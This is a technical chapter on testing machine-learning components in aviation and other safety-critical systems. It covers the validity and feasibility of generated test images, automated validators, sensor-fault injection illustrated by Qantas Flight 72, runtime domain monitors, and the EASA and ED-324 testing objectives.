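### Validity, label preservation and feasibility

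A failing image counts as evidence of a defect that matters in service only if it passes three checks. First, it must be valid, meaning that it belongs to the component's input domain. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. Second, the change to the image must preserve its label. Test generators report a failure when the model's output differs from the original image's correct answer, so that answer must still be correct after the change. Third, the scene must be feasible, meaning that this particular system could encounter it in operation.

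Suppose a camera system at Singapore's Changi Airport warns of obstacles on the runway, and a tester uses an image editor to alter photographs of the empty runway.

| Altered image | Valid | Label preserved | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Snow on the runway | Yes | Yes | No |
| A baggage cart that the editor added by mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rain so dense that the image is plain grey | No | Nobody can tell | Yes |

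A person can see that the snowy image shows an empty runway, so the image is valid and its label is still correct. But Changi is near sea level and about 1° north of the equator, so it does not snow there. A false alarm on this image is therefore irrelevant to the system's use at Changi, although the image would be a fair test of a system in Oslo.

The grey image shows that an invalid input can be feasible. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini et al., 2025) describes a similar case at SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for defects in power-grid equipment. The company altered South Korean photographs to imitate Canadian winters. One result was a white-out, which the paper classes as invalid because even an expert could not find a defect in it. But white-outs do happen in Canada, so although the image can't be used to measure how well the model finds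 defects, it can be used to test whether the system reports that visibility is too poor to find them.

A generated image can look realistic and still show an infeasible case. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people were only slightly better than chance at telling generated content from real content. Testers can do better by checking each photograph's recorded place and time, and the generator's change, against the constraints of the operational design domain (ODD). A person still has to spot anything in the image that the generator added without being asked.

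### Human judgements of five test generators

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge the output of five generators. DeepXplore adds small patches or changes the lighting, and DLFuzz adds noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit.

The researchers used three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of everyday objects (ImageNet). Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit datasets. All except DeepJanus, which could not represent everyday objects, also produced 20 for ImageNet, bringing the total to 1,080. The digit images were all supposed to show a 5, and the ImageNet images a pizza.

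The researchers recruited 220 people through an online work platform and showed each image to two of them. Each person chose a class for the image or answered that it did not belong to the domain. The researchers excluded images on which the two disagreed about validity. The label figures in the table are shares of the valid images.

| Generator | Handwritten digits: valid / label preserved | House numbers: valid / label preserved | Objects: valid / label preserved |
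|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

Most of the images were valid, but many no longer matched their labels. Of the house-number images Sinvad generated, 90% were valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. If a generator turns a 5 into a 1, the stored label is wrong, so a model that answers 1 is correct.

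Of the 500 failing house-number images, both assessors accepted 296 as valid, and about 114 of those kept their label. People therefore confirmed about 23% of the reported failures, compared with 72% for handwritten digits and 76% for objects. The true share for house numbers may be somewhat higher, because the assessors disagreed on 134 of these small, blurry images, and some of those may have been sound tests.

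An altered image that no longer fits its original label can still reveal an error. If people see a 3 and the model outputs 8, the model is wrong whatever the original showed. Testers can keep such failures by storing each altered image with the label people gave it.

### Newer generators

Two years later, in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of generative model within the same search program: generative adversarial networks (GANs), diffusion models, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. Each model supplied 100 starting images per task, and the search changed the numbers behind each image until the classifier made a mistake. In all, 364 people judged the results. The table shows how many failures were valid and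 kept their label when the search took its larger steps.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits. Part of its advantage arose before the search began, because the search can only start from an image that the classifier recognises, and the classifier recognised just 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears. Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on the small photographs, but their counts are 37 and 5, which is 32 more labels and about 7 times as many.

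Larger search steps found failures sooner and did not consistently reduce validity. However, the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds to produce each small photograph, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the GAN.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to raise validity by pulling a GAN's images towards the average. If w is the list of numbers behind an image and w̄ is the average list, the generator uses

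w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where ψ = 1 leaves the image alone and smaller values make it more typical. An automated screen removed implausible images, and people then judged 25 of the remaining images at each setting. For handwritten digits, the valid share rose from 44% at ψ = 1 to 80% at ψ = 0.6. For small photographs it was between 52% and 68%, so between 32% and 48% of the judged images were invalid even though they had passed the screen. These shares are rough, since 44% of 25 images is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 24% and 65%.

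The digits also became more alike as ψ fell, with the average difference between valid images dropping from 0.194 to 0.152. The method gains validity partly by producing fewer unusual images, which is a drawback when searching for corner cases.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the naturalness of four generators' output using an automatic measure of image distance. Such a measure takes little compute, but it can't replace checking the label, because fog can change an image a lot without changing the correct answer, and one extra stroke can turn a 5 into a 6.

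### How automated validators decide

People can't inspect every image in a large campaign. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes recent studies as using both automated measures and manual inspection. Many automated validators use a VAE trained on the same images as the component. A VAE usually rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator compares the image x with its reconstruction x̂ and accepts it if the error is below a threshold τ:

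‖x − x̂‖² ≤ τ

The main difficulty is choosing the threshold τ. SelfOracle, a validator first developed for self-driving cars, fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets τ so that only a chosen share of ordinary images have errors above it. Riccio and Tonella set this share to 0.01%.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) proposed a different method in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV. The method estimates the likelihood of the original image given the reconstruction. It then chooses the threshold that best separates images of the kind the component handles from images chosen to be different, such as pictures of clothing for a component that reads digits.

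Both validators tend to reject images that are unusual but valid. A VAE learns little about features that are rare in its training data. For example, all the original handwritten digits have a black background, so faint noise that a person would ignore can push an image over the threshold. DeepJanus generated its house numbers in black and white, and both validators rejected all 46 that people had accepted.

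A validator with a low false-alarm rate can still reject every example of a rare condition. If one training image in 10,000 shows a dust storm, a validator can reject all the dust storms while rejecting only 0.01% of the training images. DAIV's threshold has a similar weakness, because telling digits from clothing is easy, and a validator that does it well may still be unable to tell an unusual digit from a ruined one.

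Validators can also be too lenient. On the object photographs, both validators accepted every generated image, including those from Sinvad that people found meaningless. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns to rebuild almost any texture, whether or not the textures form an object.

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, and consider this a good match. Their counts for the 914 images on which both assessors agreed support a less favourable view.

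| | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accepting every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images accepted (of 819) | 603 (74%) | 712 (87%) | 819 (100%) |
| Invalid images rejected (of 95) | 40 (42%) | 29 (31%) | 0 (0%) |
| Agreement with people | 70% | 81% | 90% |

A program that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often than either validator did. About four-fifths of the images each validator rejected were valid, and a tester using it would have discarded them. The validators would do better against such a program on a set with more invalid images.

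### Invalid tests and coverage

Dola and colleagues used their validator to check tests that three generators produced for eight networks that recognize digits or house numbers. On average, the validator classified 42% of the tests as invalid, and it rejected every test from DeepConcolic.

The 42% figure depends heavily on the validator. For DLFuzz's handwritten digits, the VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of the tests on three networks and less than 1% on a fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with another generative model, PixelCNN++, it rejected all the tests. Riccio and Tonella's human assessors later accepted every DLFuzz digit they agreed on. The two studies used different runs of DLFuzz, but the contrast suggests that the validators were detecting noise that doesn't stop people from reading the digit.

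Dola and colleagues also measured how the rejected tests affected neuron coverage and three related criteria. In a network of 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons, and adding 100 rejected tests raised the total to 42. Across all networks, generators and criteria, the rejected tests matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. Excluding DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests and accounts for a third of those comparisons, the figure is about 59%.

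Even so, testers who use coverage to decide when to stop should calculate it after removing invalid inputs.

Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's likelihood to DeepXplore's search objective. For handwritten digits, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original objective. However, they used the same VAE to check validity, so the gain may partly be an artefact of optimising for that check.

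### How much change people tolerate

A tester can also limit changes to those that leave human performance intact. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured this limit for eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness. They expressed the size of each change as

Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They set Δ to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.

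About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues sorted the images by Δ and used a statistical test to find the value at which people became significantly less accurate than on the original images. For ImageNet photographs, this limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for colour changes.

Within these limits, the component should be as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met this requirement with 95% confidence, although some came close. For example, adding noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 99.5% to 99.1%.

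Unlike a cap on pixel changes, the method can allow heavy frost or blur while keeping the label correct. But each limit is an average, so it will accept some unreadable images and reject some clear ones. The limits also depend on the images and the task. For the low-resolution photographs in CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was only 0.61. Recognizing a car takes less detail than recognizing a cracked insulator, so a limit set for cars may be far too loose for defects.

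Human performance may also be too low a standard. A landing aid that uses a thermal camera may have to find a runway in fog that hides it from the pilot. The limits are also unrelated to feasibility, since a photograph from Changi with frost on the lens can fall well within them.

### Sharing the work between people and a program

Ghobari and colleagues combined automated checks with human judgement. SmartInside AI generated nine versions of each of 847 photographs of power-grid equipment, showing rain, fog or snow at light, moderate or heavy intensity. Two trained labellers rejected distorted or illogical images. The labellers could not reliably tell whether a crack had vanished or appeared, so the company's experts then reviewed every image the labellers had passed. After the researchers removed images on which the labellers disagreed, 6,493 remained, of which 54.2% were valid.

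The tool HiL-TV calculates 13 measures of the difference between an original image and its altered version. A classifier uses them to predict whether the altered image is valid. The tool accepts confident predictions, sends a sample of the uncertain images to a person, and retrains the classifier on the answers. It reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On the small public photographs from Hu and colleagues' experiment, the same accuracies required people to label 48.8% and 82.1%.

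These accuracy figures include the images that people labelled, which the experiment counted as correct. An overall accuracy of 96% therefore means the program was wrong on about 5% of the images it judged on its own.

VAE reconstruction error barely correlated with validity on the power-grid images (0.02), while a measure that compared high-level features of the two images had a correlation of 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues suspect the VAE did poorly because they had not adapted its design to these images. Many testers would have the same problem, because adapting the design takes time and expertise.

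HiL-TV also misses the classifier's confident mistakes, because a person reviews only the images the classifier is uncertain about.

### What a validator keeps and discards

Suppose a test campaign produces 1,000 images that cause failures, and 800 of them are valid. A validator accepts 90% of the valid images and rejects 70% of the invalid ones.

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 720 | 60 | 780 |
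| Discarded | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| **Total** | **800** | **200** | **1,000** |

Only 7.7% of the kept images are invalid, down from 20%, but the validator has also discarded 80 real failures, which make up 36% of the discarded set. As with a wrong constraint, the harmless error is easier to notice. Someone will probably find the 60 remaining invalid images during debugging, but nobody will notice the 80 discarded failures without opening the discarded set.

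The 80 valid failures that the validator rejects are also unlikely to be a random sample of the 800. Suppose 100 of the 800 show rare weather, and the validator accepts 665 of the 700 ordinary images (95%) but only 55 of the 100 rare ones. It still accepts 720 of the 800 (90%), but it rejects nearly half of the failures that corner-case testing is meant to find.

The results also depend on how many of the failures are valid. If only 200 of the 1,000 were valid, the same validator would keep 180 valid images and 240 invalid ones. A tester therefore can't use a validator's performance on one generator's output to predict its performance on another's.

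### Auditing the discarded set

The best way to audit 220 discarded images is to look at all of them, which takes each reviewer about 37 minutes at ten seconds per image. If there are too many to review, testers can draw a random sample. For example, if reviewers find 18 valid images in a sample of 50, probably about 50 to 110 of the 220 discarded images are valid.

A simple random sample may include very few images of a rare condition. Testers should group the discarded images by generator and by condition, such as night, snow or low sun, and sample each group separately. If the validator discarded 5% of the daylight images and 45% of the snowy ones, the snowy ones need a full review and the validator probably needs a different threshold for snow.

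Two people should judge each image independently, and at least one should know the domain well enough to check the label. It helps to mix in images that the validator accepted and hide its verdicts, because reviewers who know that a program rejected every image may be inclined to do the same. Reviewing the accepted images also helps estimate how many invalid ones the validator missed. When reviewers disagree, a third person should decide, or the image should stay in the set, marked as uncertain. Dropping disputed images is acceptable in research, but in a safety campaign it may remove the hardest feasible conditions.

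Testers who have collected real photographs of rare conditions to look for gaps in the generator can also run them through the validator and count how many it rejects. If the validator rejects 60 of 200 real photographs taken in rain at night, it will probably reject many valid generated images of the same condition.

Images that reviewers reinstate must still pass the feasibility check. Testers should record why they discard each image, because some reasons apply only to one system. For example, if the operator of the Changi system later installs it in Oslo, the images of a snowy runway will become useful tests.

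## When infeasible inputs should be tested

Some infeasible inputs should still be tested because a fault can produce them. No aircraft stands still at 15,000 feet, but a blocked pitot tube can cause a component to receive an airspeed of zero at that altitude. Testers can leave out an image of a snowy runway at Singapore's Changi Airport, because neither the weather nor any likely fault will produce it.

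Testers commonly keep infeasible inputs for four reasons: a sensor may fail, the operational design domain (ODD) may be wrong, testers must check that the system's monitors reject the inputs they should, and an attacker may supply inputs that would not occur naturally. Each reason justifies testing only some infeasible inputs.

### What the world can do and what the component can receive

The constraints in an ODD describe states of the world. A component only ever receives measurements of those states, which also depend on the sensors:

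x = m(w, s)

Here w is the true state, s is the condition of the sensors and wiring, and x is the input the component receives. While the sensors are working properly, x stays close to a feasible state because w is feasible. After a fault, x can be almost anything the data format allows.

If the aircraft with the blocked pitot tube is actually climbing through 15,000 feet at Mach 0.35, engineers know which control settings are safe for that climb, even though no setting is right for an aircraft standing still in mid-air. A sensor-fault test should therefore start from a feasible flight and corrupt one of its measurements, so that the tester has a true state to judge the result against.

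Starting from faults also limits the number of tests. Sensors tend to fail in familiar ways: a reading sticks, drops to zero, drifts, jumps, arrives late or stops arriving. For a component with 14 inputs, such as the helicopter weight estimator, these six failure modes give 84 single faults to inject into each chosen flight. A norm-bounded search instead changes all 14 inputs at once by unrelated amounts, which few real faults would do.

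Some faults produce inputs that look feasible. If a partly blocked tube gives Mach 0.2 at 5,000 feet when the true speed is Mach 0.35, the component receives an ordinary take-off state, and no check against the ODD will catch the error. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking inputs from dissimilar sources for data errors that fall inside the domain, and this applies here too. A campaign that injects only infeasible readings would never test that cross-check on the errors an ODD check misses.

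### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. Three air data inertial reference units supplied its other systems with values such as speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. One unit began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, for all flight parameters. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down, according to the official investigation, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. FlightGlobal reported that the pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds and that a milder one followed nearly three minutes later.

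The aircraft was never in the state that the data described. The investigators concluded that the unit had probably labelled one parameter's value as another, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive as an angle of attack. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* recounts that the same unit set off false stall and overspeed warnings, although an aircraft in steady cruise is very unlikely to be near a stall and flying too fast at the same time.

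Two defences failed. An interim report by the ATSB found that the unit had not detected its own errors, so other systems received the spikes as valid data. The flight-control computers normally averaged the angles from two units, and as a further safeguard they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds if the readings disagreed sharply. Dark Reading's *Software Bug Triggered Airplane Dive Emergency* explains that this safeguard couldn't handle false readings that arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The second spike then coincided with the computers' return to live data.

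A test with one spike would have passed, and so would most tests with two. The ATSB (2011) called the failing case "a very specific situation", and Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit could no longer affect it. The investigators knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. Testers are therefore very unlikely to find such an input in recorded flights and have to inject it. They don't need to know its cause to do this, and in this case the investigation never established what triggered the spikes.

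Engineers had written the rules in the A330's conventional software, so investigators could find the faulty one and Airbus could replace it. A trained model also returns an output for any numbers it receives, but it has no written rule that engineers can inspect to see how it handles numbers unlike its training data. So the case for injecting sensor faults is at least as strong for an ML component. The accident does not support testing with arbitrary noise, because the spikes came from a particular unit that failed in a particular way.

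### How the pass criterion changes

For a feasible corner case, the component passes if its output is correct to within the specified tolerance. For an infeasible input, the system passes if it detects the input, rejects it or falls back safely. In practice, the requirement needs two parts:

- The system stops acting on the false input within a stated time.
- The aircraft remains safe in its true state, both before and after that moment.

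The time limit depends on how quickly a wrong output can do harm. On Flight 72, a limit of two seconds would have been too long.

Whether rejection passes a test therefore depends on whether the input is feasible. The take-off component fails if it hands over control at Mach 0 and 14,470 feet, because aircraft depart from Daocheng Yading airport in those conditions and the component has to handle them. A monitor that rejected every input would pass every test with infeasible inputs but make the component useless, so testers need to report results for feasible and infeasible inputs together.

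Sometimes the system doesn't detect an infeasible input, but its output happens to be harmless. This meets the second part of the requirement but not the first. It is weak evidence of protection, because the harmless output depends on how the model extrapolates, and a slightly different reading could produce a dangerous one.

Besides filtering inputs and switching to an alternative function, Kaakai and colleagues suggest fault flags from the sensor and replacement values. A fault flag works only if the sensor detects its own fault, and the Qantas unit did not detect its fault. Testers should inject the fault upstream of the subsystem that has to intercept it, not directly into the model.

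The fallback needs its own tests because it may be less accurate than the model or depend on the same failed sensor. It also needs a rule for returning to normal operation, and this return was the weak point on Flight 72. A test should therefore continue after the fault ends, then repeat the fault at intervals close to any delay built into the system.

### Two invalid values in one test

Suppose the software around the take-off model should reject speeds above Mach 0.4 and altitudes above 15,000 feet, but a developer has typed the altitude limit as 150,000. If a tester tries Mach 0.7 at 30,000 feet, the software checks the speed first and rejects the input without checking the altitude. The test passes, and the typing error goes unnoticed. A test at Mach 0.3 and 30,000 feet would expose the error.

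Two errors can also cancel out. If a system averages two airspeed readings and the true speed is 200 knots, readings of 160 and 240 knots still average 200. Either fault alone would have shifted the average by 20 knots. Similarly, a check on average brightness can miss an image that is half white and half black, because its average is ordinary. Testers usually can't predict which errors will cancel within a trained model.

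The usual rule is therefore to use one invalid value per test. An infeasible corner case complicates this, because each of its values is valid on its own. Testers can adapt the rule by breaking one constraint per test. For Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, they should also set the airspeed to zero, so that speed and Mach number agree and the input breaks only the constraint on runway altitude. If the system rejects that input, they know which check worked.

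Tests with several invalid values are still necessary after the checks of single invalid values have passed, because one cause can corrupt several inputs. A blocked pitot tube affects both airspeed and Mach number, and the Qantas unit sent spikes on every parameter. The component with 14 inputs and six failure modes has 3,276 combinations of faults on two different inputs. Testers can shorten that list by starting with pairs of inputs that share a sensor, a power supply or a data link.

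### Whether monitors reject what they should

The clearest reason to test outside the ODD is to evaluate a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the component can be trusted with the current input. Tests that contain only valid inputs can show how often the monitor raises false alarms, but not whether it rejects the inputs it should.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with six permitted ranges. An image monitor compares brightness, saturation, pixel variety and the amount of visible edges with their usual values in the training images. The third monitor checks for values inside the network that are unlike those that accompanied correct detections.

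The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the model. Some of the images were from outside the permitted ranges. Without a monitor, the model made an error on 20.2% of the images. The rates below are derived from the published results.

| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Share of rejected images with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude (ODD) | 20.5% | 22% |
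| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding the model's errors. With all three monitors, the system rejected 39% of the images that the model handled correctly, but the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

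These figures are somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor. Its job is to enforce the permitted ranges, so it is correct to reject an image from outside them even if the model would have found the runway. The study counts such a rejection against the monitor. Testers should instead measure what share of out-of-domain inputs a domain monitor rejects and what share of in-domain inputs it accepts, and measure the prediction of model errors separately.

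The monitor also can't enforce a condition it can't observe. The ODD in this study requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the images came with no weather data, so the image monitor had to catch bad weather. The researchers tested it by adding fog, blur, noise and extra brightness at three levels of severity.

| Condition | Share of images rejected by the image monitor | Model's error rate without a monitor |
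|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 19% | 20% |
| Light fog | 40% | 24% |
| Medium fog | 79% | 26% |
| Heavy fog | 95% | 29% |
| Light noise | 99.8% | 32% |
| Medium frosted blur | 19% | 39% |

Fog is outside this ODD, so the monitor should reject every foggy image, but it accepted 60% of those with light fog. Frosted blur nearly doubled the model's error rate, but the monitor rejected no more blurred images than unaltered ones. A tester who tried only heavy fog and noise would have concluded that the monitor worked well. Tests just beyond the ODD's boundary are harder to pass than tests with obvious violations, and they are usually more informative. Each kind of violation needs its own tests near the boundary.

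### When the domain may be wrong

According to Kaakai and colleagues, a condition that belongs in the ODD can be left out because of an error in the requirements, poor data collection, or a lack of knowledge. In their example, cargo aircraft take off faster than the specified Mach 0.4. Testing at Mach 0.42, 0.45 and 0.5 would at least have shown whether the model's output deteriorates gradually or suddenly.

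This reason applies to inputs close to a boundary and to inputs excluded on weak evidence, such as an estimate of how rarely two weather extremes coincide. It doesn't apply to contradictory inputs, such as an airspeed, temperature and Mach number that cannot occur together. No missing requirement could make those feasible, so the only reasons to test them are faults and attacks.

For these tests, it is useful to record both whether the system rejected the input, as the current specification requires, and what the model would have done if the system had let the input through. In the runway study, the model was right on 78% of the images the ODD monitor rejected and 80% of those it accepted, although the researchers had trained it only on images within the permitted ranges. This suggests that developers could widen the ranges without much loss of accuracy. It would not justify switching the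 monitor off, since the developers haven't verified the rest of the system outside the current ranges.

Developers can also include a margin in a component's ODD from the start. EASA distinguishes the component's ODD from the operational domain of the whole system and, in exceptional cases, allows some of the component's ranges to extend beyond the system's to improve the model's performance. Inputs in this margin may never occur in service, but the component's output for them must still be correct because they are inside its ODD.

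### Inputs from an attacker

An attacker chooses inputs for their effect, so the rarity of a condition offers little protection. The inputs worth testing depend on what the attacker can alter. An attacker who can change only the scene in front of a camera is limited to images that a real scene could produce, while one who can change the data between the camera and the model can also create images that no scene would produce. Small, independent changes to thousands of pixels can be a realistic test of the second kind of attack, even though they imitate weather poorly.

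A safety argument can arguably leave out deliberate attacks altogether. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) do this in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* for a driverless regional train, in which one component marks the pixels of a camera image that show the track. They cite a standard definition of robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", then narrow it to circumstances relevant to the train. They exclude attacks because the train's risk analysis rated the likelihood that somebody would craft inputs to hijack the system as negligible, and because academics still question whether testing and hardening a model against such inputs is worthwhile.

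The exclusion is allowed only if developers write down the argument for it and a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways approves it. The component must also still perform well enough with sensor noise, poor lighting, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden tracks and geometric changes to the image, and testers must search for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

The first reason is sound if the risk analysis is. Anyone able to alter a train's camera data may well have simpler ways to cause harm, and testing effort is limited. But the likelihood of an attack is less stable than the likelihood of fog. It can change when an operator connects the train to a new network or when somebody publishes a weakness in the model. Developers should therefore state what access they assume an attacker has, and reopen the argument when that changes. They also need to address changes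 to the scene separately, because these require no access to the train's data.

The second reason, doubt about whether hardening a model is worthwhile, is much weaker because that doubt doesn't make an attack less likely. If an attack is plausible and the model can't resist it, the rest of the system has to defend against it.

### Abnormal inputs under DO-178C

Aviation had rules for abnormal inputs long before machine learning. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, dates from 2011 and divides test cases into normal-range and robustness cases. For the robustness cases, testers try invalid values of variables, start the system under abnormal conditions and attempt state changes that the requirements forbid. They also work out how incoming data can fail, especially complex digital data from another system, and check the protections against arithmetic overflow and exceeded time limits.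 The requirements should specify how the software responds, so testers know the expected result before running a test.

Testers choose invalid values by equivalence class, a group of values that the software should treat alike. If a range check rejects an altitude of 60,000 feet, it will almost certainly reject 61,000 feet, because the same line of code handles both. This reasoning works for the conventional software around a model, such as range checks and fallback logic. It is much less reliable for the model itself, which may produce a reasonable output for one out-of-range value and a wildly wrong output for the next.

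The draft aviation standard for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324, makes a similar division. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE assign conventional airborne software to DO-178 and the ML component to the new standard. A single sensor-fault test can involve both, since conventional code may have to catch an input before it reaches the model.

### EASA's testing objectives

EASA's 2024 Concept Paper sets objectives for developers applying for approval and suggests means of compliance for many of these objectives. Infeasible inputs come up at several stages.

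| Objective | Developer's task | Place of infeasible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements, including for ODD monitoring and detection of out-of-distribution inputs | The required response |
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD | Definition of infeasible corner cases |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across the whole ODD | None, since they are outside the ODD |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Possible out-of-distribution or adversarial tests |
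| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Repeat the stability and robustness checks on the model as converted for its final hardware | Possible out-of-distribution tests |
| IMP-11 | Test the model within the component, including with its sensors and other subsystems | Possible sensor-fault tests |

LM-12 covers the effect of expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise, on ordinary inputs and on edge and corner cases. LM-13 has three sets of tests, for difficult conditions inside the ODD (such as snow and fog for a camera), out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues note in *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, that other documents, such as ISO/IEC standards, may define robustness differently.

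The objectives cover defining infeasible corner cases but do not ensure that they are tested. "Out-of-distribution" usually means unlike the training data, and Dario and colleagues point out that such an input can still be inside the ODD. A developer could meet the out-of-distribution part of LM-13 with real snowstorms missing from the training data and never test an infeasible input such as Mach 0 at 15,000 feet. Reviewers should ask for tests of both kinds of input.

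A second difficulty is that LM-13 applies to the trained model, which often cannot reject an input. The LM-13 test can record what the model does, but whether the system detects the input has to be tested under IMP-11, where the component runs with realistic connections to its sensors. A test like a repeated spike in the angle of attack fits naturally under IMP-11.

LM-13 also describes adversarial tests more broadly than the train's safety argument does, as cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour, with or without an attacker. Ruling out attackers would therefore not rule out all of these cases. EASA suggests that developers could use mathematical search tools to find such inputs and add them to the training data, which may or may not help with feasible conditions. IMP-10 does not list adversarial tests, so a developer could limit them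 to the model before conversion.

### Rules that are still in draft

None of these objectives is binding yet, although EASA may refer to them in individual certification projects. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with its target publication date moved from June to 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due by 30 June 2027, so the first developers to apply the standard may not have them.

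According to the 2025 slides, its first issue will also be limited to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It goes no higher than assurance level C, on a scale where A is the most demanding, so an ML component that could cause a catastrophic failure of the primary flight controls would be outside its scope. Information security is also outside its scope, and the working group is preparing a separate report on it. A developer who follows the standard will need another basis for deciding which attacks to test.

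EASA is developing its own rules in two steps. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the EU's AI Act with general specifications for trustworthy AI, according to EASA's (2026) paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Comments closed in March 2026, according to Ryan, and EASA had still not answered them in September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year for the second proposal, but it had not appeared by September.

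Reviewers can raise this with applicants before the rules are final. In the same paper, EASA suggests asking whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment.

### Which part of the system is responsible

The table shows which part of the system has to handle each type of input, using the take-off component and the runway detector as examples.

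| Input type | Expected behaviour | Responsible part |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible corner case inside the model's domain | Correct output | Model |
| Feasible corner case outside the model's domain, such as Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet | Correct output without using the model | Component's input filter and alternative function |
| Infeasible reading from a failed sensor, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 feet during a climb | Detect, then replace the reading or fall back; stay safe in the true state | Surrounding subsystem |
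| False reading that looks feasible | Detect a disagreement with independent sensors | Surrounding subsystem's cross-checks |
| Real condition outside the ODD, such as fog for the runway detector | Reject and hand over safely | Out-of-domain monitor and fallback |
| Condition that the ODD may have wrongly excluded | Reject and record; developers review the ODD | Out-of-domain monitor and data recorder |
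| Deliberately altered input | Block or detect, then fall back, unless an approved argument excludes the attack | Security controls and surrounding subsystem |
| Infeasible input that no credible fault or attack can deliver | No test needed; developers record the reason | None in operation |

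## Whether training against infeasible inputs helps with feasible ones

Developers usually end a test campaign by retraining the model on the failures it found. If the test generator ignored the constraints, many of those failures may come from infeasible inputs. Training on them takes little extra effort, but it is worthwhile only if the model also gets better at feasible inputs. In published experiments, the benefit has ranged from complete protection to none, and retraining has sometimes made ordinary performance worse.

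Developers can train on an input only if they know the correct answer. A picture of snow on the runway at Changi is infeasible, but it still shows an empty runway, so its label is clear. No control setting is correct for an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet. If developers invent one, the model may learn to give a similar answer at Mach 0 and 14,470 feet, which is feasible because aircraft take off at that altitude. Inputs with no correct answer belong in tests of the out-of-domain monitor, not in the model's training data.

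### Text, network traffic and malware

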